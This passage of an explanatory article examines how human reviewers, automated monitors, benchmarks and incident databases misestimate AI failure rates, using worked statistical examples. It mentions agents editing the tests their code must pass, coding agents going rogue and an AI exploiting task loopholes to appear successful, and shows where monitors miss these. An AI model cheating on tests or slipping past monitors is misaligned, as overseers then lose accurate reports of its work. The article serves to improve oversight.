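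The same pattern appears when people search for a target among other objects. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) lowered the share of displays containing a target from 80% to 20%. The 106 people who got feedback missed more targets, while the 98 who got none had more false alarms and no reliable change in misses.

But feedback can't be the full explanation. In a study of fingerprint examiners that Lyu and colleagues cite, rarity increased misses with feedback but had no effect without it. In a second experiment of their own, which used shapes instead of colours, people who had just done the task with feedback didn't widen their definition, apparently because they kept the higher criterion they had learned. And the radiologists in the clinic missed many rare cancers even though nobody told them after each scan whether they were right.

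Which errors people hear about may matter. A radiologist who wrongly recalls a patient will often find out within weeks, but she may not learn of a missed cancer for years, if at all. People who review AI outputs are in a similar position. An engineer will probably tell a reviewer if she escalates a harmless session, but most likely nobody will notice if she passes a failure. Feedback mostly about false alarms ought to push her towards missing failures, while a reviewer who never hears what happened to her cases seems more likely to widen her definition of failure. Nobody appears to have tested either prediction on people who review AI outputs, and Lyu and colleagues say that the effects of delayed or partial feedback are still unknown.

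The direction matters when an organisation tracks its failure rate over time. Suppose a team reviews 100,000 sessions before a major upgrade and another 100,000 after it. The upgrade cuts clear failures from 1,000 to 100. In each set, another 2,000 sessions are borderline but acceptable under the organisation's definition. At first, reviewers record 90% of the clear failures and 10% of the borderline sessions.

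| | Clear failures recorded | Borderline sessions recorded | Total | Apparent fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 900 | 200 | 1,100 | |
| After, same criterion | 90 | 200 | 290 | 74% |
| After, higher criterion (70% and 5%) | 70 | 100 | 170 | 85% |
| After, lower criterion (95% and 30%) | 95 | 600 | 695 | 37% |

Failures actually fell by 90%. If the definition widened until reviewers recorded half the borderline sessions, the total would hardly fall, and the upgrade would seem to have achieved nothing. The higher criterion gives the estimate closest to the true fall, but only because it excludes many borderline sessions that shouldn't have counted. Reviewers using it also miss 30 of the 100 remaining failures.

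### From the queue to the unflagged sessions

In the million-session example, a reviewer who reads 500 flagged sessions a month will encounter about 41 failures. If she switches to auditing unflagged sessions at the same pace, she will encounter one about every 20 months. Her record on the queue is therefore weak evidence of how well she will do on the audit. Unflagged sessions are also harder to judge, because the monitor has already removed the failures it could detect, so her discrimination may be worse, in addition to any change in her criterion.

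No experiment described here used targets as rare as 0.01% overall. The 30% miss rate from mammography should not be applied to an audit, but there is little reason to expect a reviewer to do better on failures a hundred times rarer than those cancers.

False alarms can distort the audit even more than misses. Suppose the reviewer reads 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged sessions, which should contain about one failure. If she mistakes one in every 1,000 acceptable sessions for a failure, she will record about ten false failures along with the real one. Each recorded failure represents about 99 among all unflagged sessions, so she would estimate that the monitor missed about 1,090 failures, when it actually missed 100. With the 900 that the monitor caught, her total would be almost 2,000, twice the true total of 1,000. If she instead makes no false alarms but overlooks the one real failure,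 her total would be 900.

A second reviewer can quickly correct the false alarms by rechecking the 11 flagged sessions, but would have to reread the other 9,989 to find any failures the first reviewer missed.

### One visible failure and the next task

People who supervise a coding agent as it works have to decide how closely to check each result, even though they don't see a monitor's queue. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with an agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail. In the other two, it had a silent defect, meaning the code still passed those checks. One silent defect ignored refunds when adding up a customer's bill.

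Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the required checks, but they often reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code, neither of which was likely to expose the problem. In five cases, a participant's own test revealed the defect, but the participant didn't realise it.

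People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more alert, but that a single success may undo this.

The result is interesting but rests on little data. The 24 cases came from 12 people and the 11 from six, and one more fix in the smaller group would have doubled its rate to 18%. The tasks also varied in difficulty, with between 8% and 75% of people fixing the defect, though the groups still differed after an adjustment for this. Overall, people fixed silent defects about as often before a visible failure (38.9%) as after one (40%). If alertness had simply worn off, the smaller group's rate should have returned to about 39%, not dropped to 9%. Chance, or six people who happened to be less careful, probably explains part of the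 gap.

The experiment doesn't test how rare failures affect reviewers either, because two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect. If anything, that makes the 39% figure more worrying, because people missed most of the silent defects even though the agent was wrong far more often than most agents are in real use.

### Practice sessions and planted cases

The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a Scientific American article by one of the mammography study's researchers, says people have little voluntary control over it, so telling reviewers to concentrate probably won't be enough. Wolfe and other colleagues tried seven remedies in the laboratory, including slowing people down and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one improved detection, which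 was to place short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback among the ordinary trials. False alarms rose too, as they would if the bursts mainly made people more willing to report a target.

That is a good trade for an audit of unflagged sessions. If practice raised the reviewer's false alarms from one in 1,000 to three in 1,000, a colleague would have to recheck about 30 sessions instead of ten. It makes less sense for an overloaded team with a queue that is already mostly false alarms. A practice session could use 20 old cases, half of them failures, and show the answer after each. But the laboratory results come from simple images, and nobody knows how long the benefit would last for someone reading transcripts.

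The *Looks Fine to Me* experiment offers a little evidence from code. Participants saw how their first three solutions had done before they started the second three, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted the second time, though no more frequent. The experiment had no group without feedback, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

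Another option is to plant known failures in the normal workload, as airports do with fake weapons, so that reviewers don't encounter failures too rarely. Evans and colleagues suggest this for routine quality checks. It is less clear whether planted cases improve detection enough to justify the extra reading. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each scan.

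Planted cases can also inflate the recorded failure rate. Suppose an organisation adds 100 planted failures to the 10,000 unflagged sessions in the audit. About 1% of the sessions the reviewer sees are then failures, 100 times the real rate. If she catches 70 planted failures and the one real one, and someone forgets to remove the planted ones from the count, the recorded failure rate for unflagged sessions will be 0.7% instead of 0.01%. Every planted case therefore needs a label that is hidden from the reviewer but visible to whoever counts the failures.

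The reviewer will still remember the planted cases after they are removed from the count. If asked how often the system fails, she may well base her answer on a workload in which 99% of the failures were fake. Telling her afterwards how many were planted should help, but the experiments on selection neglect suggest that she won't fully correct for it. Her catch rate was 70% when 1% of cases were failures, and it would probably be lower in a batch with nothing planted, so the organisation shouldn't use the 70% figure to correct results from ordinary batches.

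In the mammography study, radiologists found out that a scan was planted only if they tried to report it as abnormal. This prevented false reports about patients who didn't exist, but the radiologists never learned which planted cancers they had missed. A company that wants its planted cases to train reviewers as well as test them should tell reviewers about their misses.

Clear-cut planted failures can't show whether reviewers' definition of failure has widened. To test that, an organisation could mix in borderline sessions that the team judged a year earlier, without identifying them. If reviewers called 10% of those sessions failures last year and call 30% of them failures now, their definition has widened, and at least part of any rise in the recorded failure rate comes from that change.

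## Automated monitors trained and tested on unrepresentative cases

Automated monitors don't get tired or bored as human reviewers do, but their scores partly reflect how common failures were in their training data. Ordinary traffic contains too few failures to train a monitor well, so the mix of cases in training seldom matches the mix in use. The tests developers use to show that a monitor works have the same mismatch.

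Class imbalance and label shift are different problems that are easily confused. Class imbalance means that one kind of case is much rarer than the other. At a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 10,000 sessions contains about ten failures, which is too few to learn much from, and a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time. Label shift means that failures become more or less common, while the typical features of failures and of acceptable outputs stay the same. Class imbalance can badly affect a monitor trained and used on the same traffic, even without label shift. Developers often deal with the imbalance by collecting extra failures until they make up half the training set, but this creates label shift because the base rate drops from 50% in training to 0.1% in use.

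*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose model sorts customer messages and passes a message to a person whenever it is less than 90% confident. The bank chose that threshold when one message in ten was a complaint. After a service outage, four in ten are complaints. The model and the threshold haven't changed, and each kind of message looks the same as before, but answers the model gives with 90% confidence may now be right more or less often than they were.

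### Correcting a score for a new base rate

Suppose a monitor's scores are well calibrated for its training set, so that 90% of the training cases with a score of 90% are failures. By Bayes' rule in odds form, the score combines the evidence in the session with the base rate:

odds in training = evidence ratio × base-rate odds in training

odds in use = evidence ratio × base-rate odds in use

The evidence ratio is how many times more likely a failure is to have these features than an acceptable session is. Under label shift it is the same in training and in use, so dividing one equation by the other removes it:

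odds in use = odds in training × (base-rate odds in use / base-rate odds in training)

A monitor's score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that a case is a failure. If half the training cases were failures, the overall odds of failure in training were 1 to 1. At a base rate of 0.1%, the overall odds in use are 1 to 999. The corrected odds for the case are therefore 9 to 999, which is a probability of about 0.9%.

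| Score from a monitor trained on balanced data | Corrected, base rate 1% | Corrected, base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 50% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 91% | 50% |

The correction never changes the order of the sessions, so it makes no difference to a team that just reads the highest-scoring ones first. It matters when someone treats the score as a probability, uses a fixed threshold such as 90%, or adds up the scores to estimate the number of failures.

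Small differences at the top end of the scale also matter a lot. At a base rate of 0.1%, a session scored 99% is probably fine, while one scored 99.9% is as likely as not to be a failure. Few language models give scores that precise. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can foresee unethical actions, compared models' estimates of risk with human ratings of the same cases. Most of the models, including GPT-5.4, gave overconfident and polarised estimates, while the human ratings were spread fairly evenly over the scale.

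### Estimating the new base rate without labels

The correction requires the base rate of failures in use, which is usually unknown. Under label shift, one can estimate this rate from the monitor's outputs on new traffic without reviewing that traffic.

The confusion-matrix method starts from the flag rate. A confusion matrix is a table of how often a classifier gives each verdict for each true class, and for a monitor it comes down to the sensitivity *s* and the false-positive rate *f*. The earlier formula for the flag rate rearranges to

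*p* = (flag rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the million-session example, this gives (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.1%, the correct base rate. A developer can measure *s* and *f* once on labelled test cases and then needs only the flag rate. Statisticians use the same formula to correct a measured prevalence for a judge's errors. With more than two classes, the method uses one equation per verdict.

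Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, studied this method, which epidemiologists had described by 1966, in the setting of modern machine learning. Their example is a model that predicts pneumonia from X-rays. It flags about 0.1% of patients in autumn and 5% in January. They proved that the estimate approaches the truth as the samples grow, under three conditions:

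1. Each class keeps its typical features.
2. Every class that occurs in use also occurred in training.
3. The confusion matrix is invertible, which for a monitor just means that *s* and *f* differ.

The classifier's scores don't have to be calibrated, or even very accurate, which is an advantage with language models. But the method is fragile when failures are rare. If the developer measured the false-positive rate as 0.9% instead of the true 1%, the estimated base rate in the example would be 0.21%, about twice the true rate. If the developer measured it as 1.1%, the estimate would be slightly below zero. Lipton and colleagues warn that the method can give negative weights to rare classes, and they set those weights to zero before retraining. An overseer who set the negative estimate to zero would conclude that there were no failures. Even with 9,900 labelled acceptable sessions, the measured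 false-positive rate would typically be off by about 0.1 percentage points, which is as large as the base rate.

The false-positive rate can also change after the developer measures it. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested models that check whether the references in academic papers are real. Claude Opus 4.7, accessed through a hosted service, wrongly flagged 7.2% of genuine references in May 2026 and 15.4% of the same references in September. Suppose that in both months 2% of references were fabricated and the model caught 91% of them. Someone who applied the May error rates to the September flags would estimate that 11.6% of references were fabricated.

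Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, proposed a different method in 2002. It uses expectation-maximisation (EM), a general technique for estimating quantities that depend on missing information, in this case the true labels. It works as follows:

1. Take the training base rate as a first guess at the base rate in use.
2. Correct every new session's score to the current guess, using the odds formula above.
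3. Average the corrected scores. The average is the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Suppose a monitor trained on balanced data gives only two scores, 90% and 10%, and both are calibrated. On 1,000 new sessions, it scores 180 at 90% and the other 820 at 10%.

| Round | Guess | A score of 90% becomes | A score of 10% becomes | Average, used as the next guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
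| 1 | 50% | 90% | 10% | 24.4% |
| 2 | 24.4% | 74.4% | 3.5% | 16.2% |
| 3 | 16.2% | 63.6% | 2.1% | 13.2% |
| 4 | 13.2% | 57.7% | 1.7% | 11.7% |
| Eventually | 10% | 50% | 1.2% | 10% |

The guesses settle at 10% because that is the only base rate in this example that equals the average of the corrected scores it produces. The confusion-matrix method would give the same answer here. EM does better when scores are graded because it uses each score's value, not just which side of a threshold it falls on.

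Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on artificial data with a small neural network trained on equal numbers of two classes. When one class made up 10% of the new cases, EM estimated 14.7% and the confusion-matrix method 18.1%. When it made up 90%, they estimated 85.6% and 80.9%. Both methods' estimates were too close to the 50% in the training data. When the class made up 10% of cases, using the EM estimate still raised the network's accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% it reached with the true base rate. But an error of almost five percentage points would make an estimate useless if the true base rate were 0.1%.

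EM's main weakness is that it needs calibrated scores. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) reports that EM with careful calibration has been the most accurate approach in earlier comparisons, and proposes a method that needs only the most likely class for each case to be right. The method counts the cases the classifier is confident about, then works through the rest in order of confidence, correcting each one with the running count. It beat EM on two standard image datasets. However, it assumes that confident verdicts are nearly always correct, and in the million-session example 91.7% of the flags are wrong, so the result may not hold for rare failures.

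A prompted language model has no training base rate to start from, because nobody trained it on a labelled set of failures. Iqbal and colleagues tried starting from the model's average prediction on a set of unlabelled examples. They tested this on Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for a list of options, by changing how common each class was in five datasets. EM reduced Jev's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech. Those two datasets had the largest error to begin with. The effect on the other three was not statistically significant, and recalibrating with labelled examples helped far more. A team that can label even a few hundred cases should probably do that before relying on EM.

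Both estimators also assume that failures keep looking the same, which is doubtful after a model upgrade. The earlier monitor catches 95% of blatant failures and 20% of subtle ones, so if a million sessions contain 800 blatant failures and 200 subtle ones, its sensitivity is 80%. Suppose an upgrade then removes every blatant failure. The monitor catches 40 of the 200 that remain, but someone who still assumes a sensitivity of 80% will estimate that there are about 50 and conclude that failures fell by 95%, when they fell by 80%.

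### When the correction does harm

The prior correction applies only if the developer chose the training cases by their label and not by their features. Saerens and colleagues state this condition in their derivation.

Suppose an agent runs 100,000 sessions and fails in 1,000 of them. It deletes files in 10,000 sessions and fails in 500 of those, a rate of 5%. The other 500 failures are among the 90,000 sessions without a deletion, a rate of 0.56%. A monitor whose only input is whether the agent deleted files should give a failure probability of 5% for sessions with a deletion and 0.56% for the rest.

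The developer selects training sessions by label, taking all 1,000 failures and a random 1,000 acceptable sessions. Deletions occur in 500 of the failures and about 96 of the acceptable sessions, so 84% of the deletion sessions in the training set are failures. That figure is far too high, but the prior correction brings it back to 5%. The correction works because the failures and acceptable sessions in the training set each resemble those in use.

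The developer selects sessions by a feature, labeling 1,000 random sessions with a deletion and 1,000 without. About 56 are failures, or 2.8% of the set, which is higher than the true base rate of 1%. But 5% of the deletion sessions are failures, the same rate as in use. Applying the correction for differing base rates would wrongly reduce that 5% to 1.8%.

The developer uses sessions that users complained about, so the selection depends on information the monitor lacks. Users notice missing files, so they complain about 40% of the failures with a deletion but only 4% of the other failures. They also complain about 1% of acceptable sessions. In this set, 68% of the sessions with a deletion are failures. The correction lowers that to 8.7%, which is still too high. For sessions without a deletion, it gives a failure rate of 0.1%, which is too low.

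| How the developer chose cases | Deletion, uncorrected | Deletion, corrected | No deletion, uncorrected | No deletion, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By label | 84% | 5% | 36% | 0.56% |
| By whether the agent deleted files | 5% | 1.8% | 0.56% | 0.2% |
| By user complaints | 68% | 8.7% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| True rate in use | 5% | 5% | 0.56% | 0.56% |

Selecting cases by their features produces what statisticians call covariate shift, in which the features become more or less common but the probability of failure given those features stays the same. According to Lipton and colleagues, neither label shift nor covariate shift holds when something unobserved affects both the features and the label. Neither holds for the complaints, because they depend on both whether the session failed and what kind of failure it was. If users had complained about the same share of each kind of failure, the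 prior correction would have worked. *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026) also lists concept shift, in which the features stay equally common but their relation to the label changes. This happens when an organisation widens its definition of failure, and relabelling the cases corrects it.

When reviewers read every flagged session, the sample is selected by features, because the monitor calculates its score from the session. In the million-session example, 8.3% of flagged sessions are failures, and that is the right probability for a new session that the same monitor flags. If an engineer applied the prior correction because the true base rate is 0.1%, the estimate would fall from 8.3% to 0.1%, losing all the information the flag provided.

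The flagged stream, however, contains no examples from below the threshold, so a new monitor's predictions there are extrapolations. The new monitor must also have access to all the information the old one used. If the old monitor read the agent's reasoning and the new one reads only its commands, the old score depends on information the new monitor lacks, and the flagged cases have the same problem as the complaints.

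Developers could also easily misjudge how their own data was selected. If a developer combines 1,000 confirmed flags with 1,000 random acceptable sessions, the balanced set appears to be selected by label, but it contains only failures that the old monitor found. The prior correction would fix the proportions without adding the kinds of failures that the old monitor missed.

### Retraining a monitor on its own flags

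In the selective labels problem, a decision determines which cases are labelled. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues described it in 2017 using the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant absconds only if the judge releases them. Similarly, an organisation usually learns whether a session failed only if the monitor flagged it. Measuring a monitor on such labels produces verification bias, and training the next monitor on them can make the problem worse.

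Suppose that in 2,000 sessions a month an agent edits the tests its own code has to pass, and that half of these edits are cheating. The monitor can't distinguish cheating from legitimate edits, and flags 20% of the sessions more or less at random. Reviewers read those 400 sessions and confirm 200 failures. If the engineers then record all 1,600 unflagged sessions as acceptable, the training data will contain 200 failures in 2,000 such sessions, and the retrained monitor will give them a score of 10%. If the threshold for flagging is 30%, it will flag none of them. Reviewers will confirm no cheating the next month, and a monitor retrained on that month's labels will give these sessions a score of zero, though the agent still cheats 1,000 times a month.

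Leaving the unreviewed sessions out of the training data avoids this. The monitor would then learn from 200 failures in 400 sessions and correctly give a score of 50%. But if it had flagged none of these sessions, it would have no reviewed examples to learn from, and only a random audit or a user report could reveal the problem.

A loop can also form when confirmed failures determine where people look next. Suppose a team divides 1,000 reviews a month between coding agents and research agents. Among the sessions the team might review, coding agents fail 5% of the time and research agents 4%. The team splits the first month's reviews equally, then divides each later month's in proportion to the failures it confirmed the month before.

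| Month | Reviews of coding agents | Reviews of research agents | Confirmed, coding | Confirmed, research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 25 | 20 |
| 7 | 792 | 208 | 40 | 8 |
| 13 | 936 | 64 | 47 | 3 |

After a year, coding agents account for about 95% of confirmed failures, although they fail only slightly more often than research agents. Dividing failures by reviews would still give rates of about 5% for coding agents and 4% for research agents, but someone who looked only at the counts would think research agents hardly ever fail. The team might be pleased with the new split, since it finds 49 or 50 failures a month instead of 45.

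Research on predictive policing has examined the same mechanism. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied a published policing algorithm to drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent officers mainly to neighbourhoods where police had already recorded many drug crimes, although estimates based on a health survey suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city. In 2018 Danielle Ensign and colleagues showed mathematically that a system which learns only from the crimes its own patrols discover can end up sending nearly all patrols to one area, even if crime there is only slightly more common. Including crimes reported by residents reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. To correct it, they give a discovered crime less weight the more likely police were to be patrolling that area.

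The equivalent correction for a monitor is to give a confirmed failure more weight the less likely its session was to be reviewed. This requires every session to have had a known chance of review above zero, which isn't the case when only flagged sessions are reviewed. But unlike police, an organisation that keeps its logs can still go back and review last month's unflagged sessions.

### What monitor benchmarks assume

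Evaluators need many failures to measure sensitivity, so their tests contain a much higher proportion of failures than real traffic does. This inflates precision. Four benchmarks from 2026 handle the problem differently.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 cases, exactly half of them misbehaviour, and reported only how often each monitor missed misbehaviour or raised a false alarm. This is a sound choice because neither figure assumes a base rate of misbehaviour, but readers have to work out what the rates imply in use.

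*PreAct-Bench* contains 1,000 records of agents' actions, in ethical and unethical pairs, and shows monitors only the steps before anything openly unethical happens. It assumes that 8% of cases are unethical, roughly the share of malicious requests among users' queries to chatbots, but acknowledges that users' behaviour is only a proxy for models' behaviour. At that base rate, a monitor with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10% would have a precision of 44%. No model tested reached a precision of 70% while missing at most 25% of the unethical cases.

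Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, built a test corpus in which 8.1% of coding agents' runs go rogue, meaning that the agent does something harmful outside its task. They describe 8.1% as conservative, because other benchmarks report failure rates of 24% to 82%. But those benchmarks put agents in situations designed to bring out failures, so their rates give little idea of how often agents fail in ordinary work. Their best monitor, GPT-4.1-mini with a safety prompt, had a sensitivity of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%. At 8.1%, its precision is

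0.954 × 0.081 / (0.954 × 0.081 + 0.056 × 0.919) = 60%

At a base rate of 0.1%, the same monitor would have a precision of

0.954 × 0.001 / (0.954 × 0.001 + 0.056 × 0.999) = 1.7%

Someone reviewing its flags would go from finding a failure in three flags out of five to finding one in about 60.

Kim and colleagues assume that 2% of references are fabricated. At that rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most precise of the independent verifiers, would have a precision of about 16%, and it misses more than half of the fabricated references. Claude Sonnet 4.6 catches 92% of them, but its precision would be only about 10%.

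The next table puts one monitor from each benchmark on the same footing.

| Benchmark and monitor | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Precision at the benchmark's base rate | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoMonitor-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 36% | 70% (at 50%) | 0.2% |
| *PreAct-Bench*, Gemma3-27B | 86% | about 14% | 35% (at 8%) | 0.6% |
| StepShield, GPT-4.1-mini | 95.4% | 5.6% | 60% (at 8.1%) | 1.7% |
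| HALLMARK, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% (at 2%) | 0.9% |

The 0.1% is only an illustration, and the right figure surely differs between kinds of failure. Fabricated references may well be more common than 0.1%, but 8% looks much too high for serious misbehaviour by agents. OpenAI's monitor raised moderate alerts on at most about 0.01% of trajectories, so if 8% of them involved such misbehaviour, the monitor would have missed nearly all of it.

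These monitors also run on models that are no longer the best available. Current ones probably raise fewer false alarms, but the tests are too small to show whether they raise few enough. For half its flags to be correct at a base rate of 0.1%, the StepShield monitor would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. Felicia and colleagues measured that rate on only 108 clean runs, six of which the monitor flagged. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.6% to 11.6%, so at that base rate between 0.8% and 3.6% of the monitor's flags would be correct. Even if a monitor had flagged none of the 108 runs, the test would have shown only that its false-positive rate was probably below 2.7%. Showing that the rate was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs with no false alarms.

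The clean runs in StepShield are versions of the same tasks as the rogue runs, so they may be harder to judge than ordinary sessions. If so, a monitor would have a lower false-positive rate and higher precision in use than on the benchmark. In HALLMARK, by contrast, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of genuine references to papers from before its training ended and 76% of genuine references to newer papers. A benchmark of older papers would therefore understate the false-positive rate on a current conference's submissions, and adjusting for the base rate would not correct this error.

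Sensitivity figures can also mislead. StepShield includes a detector that matches commands against 847 fixed patterns. It flagged 86% of rogue runs but also 78% of clean ones, and on rogue runs its first alert came on average five steps before the agent did anything wrong. Most of its apparent catches were false alarms in runs that later happened to go wrong.

Developers can also train a monitor on too narrow a range of failures. Yang and colleagues trained a small open model on insecure code and other safety violations in programming tasks. Its miss rate on new cases of that kind fell from 59% to zero, with few false alarms. But it missed 86% of cases in which an AI exploited loopholes in a programming task to appear successful, compared with 49% for the untrained model. Training on all their data, more than 150,000 cases, still left a miss rate of 70% on loophole cases. The prior correction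 can't help because it only rescales scores, and these failures already received low scores.

### Why a high AUROC can mislead

Many evaluations summarise a monitor's performance in one number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable session, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Because the AUROC compares one failure with one acceptable session at a time, it is the same whether failures make up half of all sessions or one in a million. This makes it convenient for comparing monitors across datasets, but also means it can't be used to estimate how many false alarms reviewers will face.

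Two monitors with the same AUROC can perform very differently in use. Suppose Monitor A scores 90% of failures above every acceptable session and scores the other 10% at random. Monitor B scores every failure above 95% of acceptable sessions but below the remaining 5%. Both have an AUROC of 95%. Monitor A can catch 90% of failures with no false alarms. Any threshold low enough for Monitor B to catch a failure also flags 5% of acceptable sessions, so if 0.1% of sessions are failures, its precision can't exceed 2%.

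The AUROC does not show this because it weights all false-positive rates equally, while only the far left of the curve is usable when failures are rare. An evaluator can avoid the problem by reporting sensitivity at a few fixed, low false-positive rates, such as 1% and 0.1%. At 1%, Monitor A's sensitivity is at least 90% and Monitor B's is zero.

### Examples in a monitor's prompt

An organisation that uses a general language model as its monitor may put a few labelled examples in the prompt instead of training the model. These examples could work like a small training set. If half of them are failures, the model might treat failures as common.

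Yang and colleagues tested four models with and without labelled examples of failures and non-failures. For GPT-4o-mini, adding examples cut the miss rate from 36% to 18% but raised the false-alarm rate from 32% to 48%, as if its threshold for flagging a failure had dropped. DeepSeek-V3 had more misses and fewer false alarms with examples. Examples can therefore shift a monitor's verdicts, but the experiment didn't vary the proportion of failures among them, so it can't show whether that proportion caused the shifts.

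The wording of a monitor's prompt can by itself have a large effect on the false-positive rate. When Kim and colleagues tried four versions of a prompt on four models, each model's false-positive rate varied by 10 to 37 percentage points, while the ranking of the models hardly changed. Anyone who estimates a base rate from a monitor's flags therefore needs to remeasure its error rates after every change to the prompt.

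The closest evidence on how the mix of examples in a prompt affects a monitor comes from ordinary text classification, where Tony Zhao and colleagues found in 2021 that GPT-3 leaned towards whichever answer was more common among the examples. GPT-3 is a very old model, and none of the four monitor benchmarks tested for the same bias, so it remains unclear whether current monitors have it. This would be easy to test by running a monitor twice on the same sessions, once with one failure among eight examples and once with seven, keeping the wording and order as similar as possible, and comparing the flag rates.

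## AI incident databases: counts without a known number of uses

Researchers, journalists and legislators who want to know how often AI fails rely mostly on public incident databases, which give a number of failures but no number of uses to divide it by. Outsiders usually lack even the number of sessions checked, which a company has when it monitors its own AI system.

### How the databases gather cases

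The two best-known collections are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). Both work mainly from news articles, but *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes large differences in how the two use those articles.

Volunteers send articles to the AI Incident Database, and editors group the articles by event and decide which events count as incidents. An incident can be any alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system. By mid-2026 the database held 1,460 incidents. 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of the submissions, and most of these contributors submitted stories they happened to read. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that a handful of people have each submitted hundreds of reports, and that the most active are current or former editors.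 The size of the database therefore depends partly on what a few people read and how much time they have.

AIM is largely automatic. It takes clusters of articles from a news-tracking service, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated stories. In mid-2026 it listed 5,312 hazards and 9,218 incidents, more than six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database. Some of those incidents are duplicates, because AIM groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a follow-up story about a lawsuit months later can appear as a new incident. AIM also picks up composite reports, which describe a pattern of harm instead of a single event.

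Neither collection counts failures in the sense used so far. A bad output that harms nobody is unlikely to be recorded as an incident, and many recorded incidents involve AI that did what its user wanted. For example, deepfakes made up about a quarter of the AI Incident Database in autumn 2025, and a scammer's fake video can be just what the scammer asked the AI to make.

### Why a count can rise

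Three factors determine how many incidents end up in a database:

recorded incidents = number of uses × failure rate per use × chance that a failure gets recorded

The first factor is the exposure, the number of uses or other opportunities in which a failure could have occurred. Suppose that over one year the use of an AI system triples, its failure rate halves, and each failure becomes twice as likely to reach the database:

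| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 100 million | 300 million | 3 times |
| Failures per million uses | 10 | 5 | half |
| Actual failures | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1.5 times |
| Chance that a failure gets recorded | 2% | 4% | 2 times |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 60 | 3 times |

Each use had become half as likely to go wrong, but someone who saw only the last row might think the system had become three times as dangerous. The last row would look the same if use and recording had stayed constant and the failure rate had tripled.

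Failure rates are harder to estimate from incident databases than from flag counts. The chance that a failure is recorded is unknown, as a monitor's sensitivity is, and the number of uses is also unknown.

News coverage can also make incidents more likely to be recorded. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, describe a post on the AI Incident Database's blog that called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* reported that a study had found such fraud on an industrial scale. A headline like that presumably prompts more reporting on deepfake fraud and more submissions to the database. Readers who neglect selection, as many of Enke's subjects did, will then assume that the higher count means more fraud.

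*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. Using shares instead of counts removes the effect of overall growth in AI news, but a theme's share can fall even as its number of reports rises. If reports about privacy rise from 100 to 150 while all reports rise from 1,000 to 3,000, privacy's share falls from 10% to 5%.

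### Which harms get lost on the way

Mengesha and colleagues list six filters a harm must pass before it appears in a public database. The examples in the right-hand column are partly theirs and partly illustrative.

| Filter | What has to happen | A harm that would probably be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody can notice the harm | A lending model scores people in certain postcodes slightly too low |
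| Attribution | Somebody recognises that AI caused it | A job applicant never learns that software rejected her |
| Recording | Somebody makes a record, and it survives | An agent corrupts files at a small firm that keeps no logs |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | A company settles a complaint confidentially |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | A local paper covers the case in a language that few contributors read |
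| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | A harm builds up over years without any single event |

The chances of passing each filter multiply. If a harm had a 50% chance of passing each of the six filters, independently of the others, only one in 64 such harms would reach the database. Differences between harms also compound. Suppose a shocking chatbot reply to a well-known person has a 90% chance of passing each filter, and an unfair credit score has a 30% chance. About 53% of the chatbot replies would reach the database, but only 0.07% of the credit scores. If the two harms were equally common, the database would contain 729 times as many chatbot replies as credit scores.

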